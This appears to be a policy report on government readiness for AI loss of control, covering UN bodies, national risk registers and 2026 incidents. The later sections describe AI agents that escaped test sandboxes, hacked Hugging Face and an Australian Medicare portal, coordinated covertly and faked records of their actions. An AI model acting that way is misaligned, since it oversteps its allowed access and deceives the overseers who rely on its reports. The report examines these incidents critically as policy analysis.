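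In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United States was among the few countries that voted against the appointments. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

The resolution that set up the panel asks for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. The panel can therefore describe the evidence on loss of control, but it isn't supposed to tell governments to pause development. It must also keep to non-military uses, which excludes some of the most dangerous ones. Nearly every country had a say in creating the panel, so its findings may carry more weight than those of national institutes in places that distrust reports from London or Washington.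 The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings, but the meeting can't adopt binding rules either.

The Security Council has much more power, because under the UN Charter its decisions can bind every member state. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In principle it could do something similar for AI, for example by requiring governments to stop anyone from developing a system they can't control.

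In practice this is very unlikely. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto it. Britain chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where one of the expert speakers warned about human extinction. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Council about increasingly powerful AI and urged governments to manage it together. Such briefings don't oblige anyone to act. That same week Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports, which suggests the United States would vote against such a resolution.

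Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement formally avoids the veto, but the G20 normally acts by consensus and its declarations are political promises, so the United States could block or ignore the agreement just as easily.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, would matter more than any UN report. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI risk. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has agreed to hold talks with China on AI.

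In such talks, the two governments can most easily agree on promises that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as a promise to warn the other quickly when an AI agent escapes and attacks its country's computers. Without a warning, the country under attack might mistake the attack for a deliberate act of war. Agreeing to slow AI development is much harder, because each government would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

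The difficulty is partly technical. Seismographs can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing something else. Researchers hope to develop verification methods that would let one country check what another's chips are doing without learning its secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the British institute to work on this, arguing that it could be an honest broker in highly technical matters because neither AI superpower created it. Narayan has also suggested that Britain could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop verification technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

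The argument that the institute could be an honest broker is weaker after September, because Chinese officials may doubt its neutrality if it could not count on seeing the newest American models until the US government had finished with them. Those doubts would matter less for verification methods if the institute published them in full, because Chinese engineers could then check for themselves that the methods work.

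## Do official risk assessments include AI catastrophe?

Britain and the United States have both included AI in official studies of serious dangers, but neither government has published its own estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. The American study, from 2024, mentions that people could lose power to AI. The British documents mostly describe AI as worsening other dangers, such as cyberattacks and fraud. Emergency planners use such studies to decide what to prepare for, so they may not plan for a danger that the studies omit.

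### How a national risk assessment works

In Britain, a government department is responsible for each serious hazard. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials consult scientists and other experts on which hazards to include in the national risk assessment. The responsible department then estimates how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do, and panels of experts with an independent chair review the results. The full assessment is classified, but the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register, for businesses, voluntary groups and local emergency planners.

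The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the register rates likelihood and impact. Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Impact also has five levels, from minor to catastrophic. Departments score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a hazard, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

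An invented example shows how this method can go wrong. Suppose a country of ten million people uses the same likelihood bands. Its main river has flooded badly in four of the past hundred years, so the chance of at least one bad flood in the next five years is about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵). Such a flood kills 200 people. Officials put the flood risk in the 5–25% band and buy boats to prepare for it.

They also ask five experts how likely it is that a runaway AI system will kill a million of the country's people in the same period. The answers are 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Nothing like this has happened before, so no one can check the answers against past events. The median answer, 0.1%, falls in the lowest band, while the mean, about 1.2%, falls two bands higher.

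The department may leave AI out because it cannot defend any of these numbers. If it uses the median, AI gets the lowest likelihood score, although a 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, compared with 37 for the flood. If the top level of the impact scale starts at 1,000 deaths, a disaster that kills a million people also scores no higher than one that kills 1,000. Officials might also decide that a million deaths is highly unlikely and plan for something milder, such as a software failure that closes the banks for a day.

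But the estimate of expected deaths is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Without the expert who said 5%, the mean would drop to under 0.3%. A government that trusted the higher figure might neglect its flood defences. Planners also have a practical reason to prefer familiar hazards. An ambulance service knows how to rehearse for a flood, but what it should rehearse for a runaway AI system is much less clear.

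Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, argued in 2023 that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks. They used a sample set of hazards to show that how risks rank depends heavily on choices that governments rarely justify, such as how many years to look ahead. They found that global catastrophes probably deserve far more attention than risk registers give them, even when counting only harm to people already alive.

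### The American assessment of 2024

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. *Senate Report 117-254* says the original bill would have created an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. The final law instead requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to consult senior officials across the government, including those at NASA and the FBI.

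The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. The Act's other category, global catastrophic risk, is broad enough to include such a future because it covers anything that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The Act doesn't name AI, so the assessment examined AI as one of the Act's "emerging technologies".

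RAND did the assessment for the two agencies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on AI and five other hazards. Its main findings are below.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
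| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Appears to be rising |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; human behaviour makes one more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Appears to be rising |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Appears to be rising |
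| Asteroid or comet | One large enough for global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, poor understanding of timing | Steady or falling |

The Act calls for an assessment of risks over the next 30 years. Over that period, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of a globally devastating impact from space is about 0.0003%. The firmest estimates are therefore for two very rare natural hazards whose risk is not rising, and a government that waited for good evidence before planning would prepare for supereruptions first.

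Willis and colleagues describe two ways AI could be catastrophic. It could worsen existing dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and potentially lead to "human disempowerment". Few official American studies mention that possibility.

The law required separate estimates for each threat only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", so RAND did not have to give a figure for AI. One section of the assessment is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The summary does give a range for nuclear war, but it runs from negligible to over 80%, which is hardly more useful to a planner than no number. A better reason to treat the two threats differently is that scientists know what nuclear weapons do to a city, whereas experts disagree about what an AI catastrophe would look like.

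The assessment also lists options for reducing each risk. For AI, these include pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of decisions in high-risk areas, and retaining the ability to change or roll back a system that causes harm. The assessment includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the department's policy.

The assessment calls AI "not applicable" for response and recovery because nobody knows how a catastrophe would unfold. That goes too far, since only some possible catastrophes would leave nobody able to respond. If AI helped someone release a virus, hospitals would need the same vaccines and protective equipment as in any other pandemic. If an AI agent spread through computer networks, officials would need to know whom to call and which systems to disconnect.

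Willis and colleagues recommend that governments write plans once an assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it. For AI, this could postpone planning indefinitely, because the most convincing evidence might be the catastrophe itself. But they also recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and planning methods that work when it cannot be reduced.

### What followed in Washington

The Act was supposed to lead to planning as well as a study. According to the U.S. Code, Homeland Security and FEMA must add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. The strategy must explain how officials would meet people's basic needs if power, water and communications had failed, state governments could barely function, and the armed forces were busy elsewhere. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and Homeland Security must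 report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

But the Act sets no deadline for the strategy, and the later deadlines start only once the strategy exists. There is no clear public record that FEMA has written the strategy or held the exercise. The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

The reporting schedule suits slow-changing risks such as volcanoes better than it suits AI. The first report to Congress was due in December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years, so the next isn't due until December 2033. RAND published its assessment in autumn 2024, before AI agents had broken into any company on their own initiative. Congress could ask for an update sooner, and the Super Intelligence Force's report, due in February 2027, may cover some of the same topics.

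### AI in the British risk register

The British government released the latest National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. It does not score AI as a risk in its own right because, since 2023, it has focused on acute risks, which are discrete events that may require an emergency response (UK Government, 2023). Officials classify AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change or antimicrobial resistance.

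AI can still affect how other risks are scored, because departments have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make easier for unskilled attackers. According to Defence Online (2026), the seven risks added this year include cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, as well as interference in British democracy. None of the additions it names involves an AI system acting outside its operators' control.

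The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which was published in July 2025 and includes 26 of them. Its entry on AI says it focuses on frontier models and warns that progress could outpace safety measures. It discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and a diagram adds that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The entry also says an AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. It doesn't mention loss of control or extinction.

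It also does not give AI a score. The government argues that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. That is reasonable for a gradual loss of influence to AI, which has no starting date and needs no emergency response. It does not fit an AI agent that escapes and attacks a power company. That would be a discrete event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government itself defines an acute risk.

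If officials added an entry for escaped AI agents, it would be unclear which time frame they should use. They might treat an escape as an accident, since no human attacker would be behind it, and estimate its likelihood over five years. But they use two years for malicious acts because those threats change quickly, and AI changes at least as quickly.

Lack of precedent can't be the whole reason for leaving out loss of control. The register rates a pandemic caused by "disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified yet, as catastrophic and gives it a 5–25% chance. Officials can at least count past pandemics, but the register also scores "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, for which they have no such record.

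The focus on acute risks also excludes dangers other than AI. When an MP asked about climate tipping points, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register covers emergencies likely to occur within two to five years (Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*). A short list of near-term emergencies is more useful to a local council deciding whether to buy pumps or generators than a long list of everything that could go wrong this century. The government also prepares for consequences that many hazards share, such as power cuts. Those preparations would help whatever the cause, though not much if people had permanently lost control of the systems that run the grid.

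In February 2026 another MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not promise that it would, but said that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that does include them, according to Parallel Parliament. The government does not appear to have published the AI register, so outsiders can't tell how likely officials consider these scenarios or whether anyone has a plan for them. Since Burnham broke up the department, it has been unclear who is responsible for the AI register.

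### Assessments in other countries

Some other governments have published documents that discuss advanced AI, but these generally aren't scored lists of national hazards. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre assessed the risks of AI for public bodies that want to use it securely in their own work (NCSC, 2026). China's national safety framework discusses loss of human control, but it is guidance on how to govern AI.

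Canada has come closer to ranking the risk of AI catastrophe. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, included "Artificial intelligence runs wild" among 35 possible disruptions, which it ranked by likelihood and impact. The description is mainly about AI spreading faster than society can adapt to it, although the title suggests loss of control. The exercise was meant to encourage long-term thinking, and no emergency service has to prepare for the disruptions it ranked.

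### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, began at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition came out in February 2026. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, Britain's AI Security Institute published it with the support of more than 30 countries, and the report describes growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

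The report treated loss of control as a separate subject. It judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. It also warned that models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them.

The report gives no single probability because experts disagree too much. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. An average of their answers would look like a measurement and hide the disagreement, as the 1.2% does in the invented example. The report is also meant to summarise the evidence, and it leaves policy recommendations to governments.

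A department that has to fill in a risk register needs to enter something for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, because readers could easily mistake a blank for zero. It could take a scenario from the report, such as an AI agent that copies itself beyond its developer's reach, and publish a range of likelihoods with a note on how weak the evidence is. Officials could then rehearse who would contact the developer and who could order a network offline, even while experts disagreed about the likelihood.

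## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about governments' readiness?

As far as the public record shows, no government discovered any of the main AI agent incidents of 2026. Either the company running the agents or the organisation they broke into noticed first, and officials heard about it later, in one case after almost three months. Officials could then secure government systems and ask questions, but had very little power over the developer.

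### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

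*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out about the attack. On 20 July, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day, eight days after the attack ended.

The first official response came on 23 July, when a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

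Eight days is fairly quick, but OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

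Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research organisations. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring system worked, although some journalists had reported that they were trying to steal the answers to their test.

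Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but that OpenAI requested it and limited it to 7–13 July. METR therefore did not establish when OpenAI first knew its agents were misbehaving, which a regulator would most want to know.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

The Australian case took much longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was using an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

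OpenAI discovered the breach by 12 August, while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency.

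The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard about the breach on 19 September, the institute after an adviser to the responsible minister had asked whether anyone had contacted it. The adviser suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia had reasonably treated the breach as an ordinary cyber incident and concentrated on fixing the weakness, but the government's own specialists on AI risk were told almost as an afterthought.

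Before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, the agency's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it "without mutual agreement". So both he and OpenAI wanted control over when the public found out.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Discovered by | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI |
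| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned that AI agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| First public response from a national government | 23 July | 24 September |
| Time from breach to public explanation | 8 days after the attack ended | 97 days |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the Medicare breach. The company took up to 54 days to notice anything, then waited at least 29 more before sending the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand the facts first.

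### Anthropic's disclosures

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that these incidents went back to April, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. There is no sign that an American agency had noticed them. The visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to the State Department became public even later.

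Anthropic has since searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the country's parliament that it found none. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that search.

### What the Australian inquiry achieved

Albanese set up a taskforce to review the government's procedures, and the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A parliamentary committee on AI then questioned the companies in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

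At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had also accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Ministers had at first mentioned four and said that the agents' activity on three of them seemed normal.

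OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately, even if it did not yet fully understand what had happened. Its systems now raise an alarm when a model in training misuses the internet, and Kwon said these alarms had allowed the company to report a new incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

These promises have not yet been carried out. Australia was considering whether the hack had broken existing law and whether to create a legal duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Information Age reported around the start of December that the government planned a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

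### A reporting law that did not apply

California law already required AI companies to report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI is based there. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition, under which a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below the law's threshold.

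National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, a category that might have applied. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR reported that about 7% of the transcripts it had evaluated contained faked records of what the agents had done. But METR described the faking as small in scale, and a regulator might not think it made a catastrophe much more likely, so Snow's answer could well have stayed the same.

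A lower threshold would not have sped up the news about Hugging Face, because the law allows 15 days and OpenAI went public within a day of learning that it was responsible. It could have led to earlier disclosure in a case like the Medicare breach. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed.

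OpenAI now says California should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass another organisation's security, Engadget reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's first AI safety law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but adds that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. California had not changed its threshold by early December.

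### Questions from Congress

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry as chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management. His letter of 9 September gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over its records on rogue AI activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the agents' behaviour.

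Hawley cited METR's assessment, but it does not establish when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own report of missed warnings gives his charge some support. His criticism of the assessment's limits is stronger, because the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and OpenAI redacted many details about that model.

On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge how safe OpenAI's models are. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report. A senator still had to ask for this information seven weeks after the disclosure, which suggests that the agencies could not simply obtain it themselves.

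Members of the House asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would fully comply, and OpenAI sent only some of the logs, a week late. A company does not have to answer a congressional letter, though a Senate committee can follow one with a subpoena. No findings from Hawley's inquiry appear to have become public by early December. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue the inquiry.

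Congress did not create any new reporting requirements or agency powers in response to the incidents. The Super Intelligence Force was considering mandatory reporting, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies for other reasons.

### The outages of November

In his December statement, Senator Sanders listed the Medicare breach together with disruptions to air travel, banking, email and a National Security Agency (NSA) network. The disruptions were real, but there is no evidence that an AI agent caused any of them.

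IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) gives the dates and stated causes of the disruptions. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November because of a software defect linked to an earlier network upgrade. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after data traffic overwhelmed its old telecommunications equipment. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase blamed slow transactions on a software bug. On 17 November, the NSA's internal network was down during what the agency called routine maintenance.

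*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers or foreign governments were involved in the outage. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed to a rush to update old systems. Warner blamed AI for the rush, saying it finds software flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them.

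Warner's explanation is plausible, but officials have publicly confirmed a link to AI only for the NSA outage. Clayton said the agency was repairing a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Microsoft ruled out AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin nevertheless repeated an unnamed expert's guess that AI had caused the separate outages (Richman and Worcester (2026), in *NSA’s internal communications system goes down*).

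The outages are therefore some evidence about the government's readiness, but not about loss of control. Mullin's department includes the main federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, which has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office. That agency would have to help find the cause of a real emergency involving an AI agent.

### Dependence on the companies

The incidents suggest that governments depend on what companies choose to tell them. The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception, because the victim noticed the attack and would probably have kept looking for the culprit. In Australia, what the government knew depended on one email.

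Even the number of known incidents comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI is using AI to search about 50 petabytes of its own data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, 20 days of searching costs as much as the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. To repeat the search, a government would need the money and access to OpenAI's data.

OpenAI voluntarily reported the Medicare breach, but people hear only about the breaches that companies find and decide to disclose, so these cases cannot show how often voluntary disclosure fails. OpenAI also had little to lose by admitting that its agent had read some health statistics, while a company that faced billions in damages would have a stronger reason to stay silent.

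### Security failures or a warning about extinction?

Others treat the incidents as contained security failures. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Sanders exaggerated when he said the agent had hacked into the healthcare system, because the portal was separate from Medicare and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Record reported that the agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and some credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models.

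The incidents did little harm, but they were not fully contained. Nobody stopped the agent in the Medicare portal, and it apparently did little damage because it was only looking for statistics. An agent with a harmful goal could have done much more damage in the same weeks. OpenAI's infrastructure also remained compromised after 13 July, the end of the period METR assessed.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents also behaved in ways that people who fear loss of control had predicted. They coordinated without permission, got around barriers and falsified records of their actions. These accounts do not describe agents seeking power for its own sake or surviving a determined attempt to shut them down, both of which would matter far more for the risk of extinction. Someone who already considers extinction plausible can reasonably see the incidents as early steps towards it, while a sceptic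 can reply that engineers regained control and repaired the damage.
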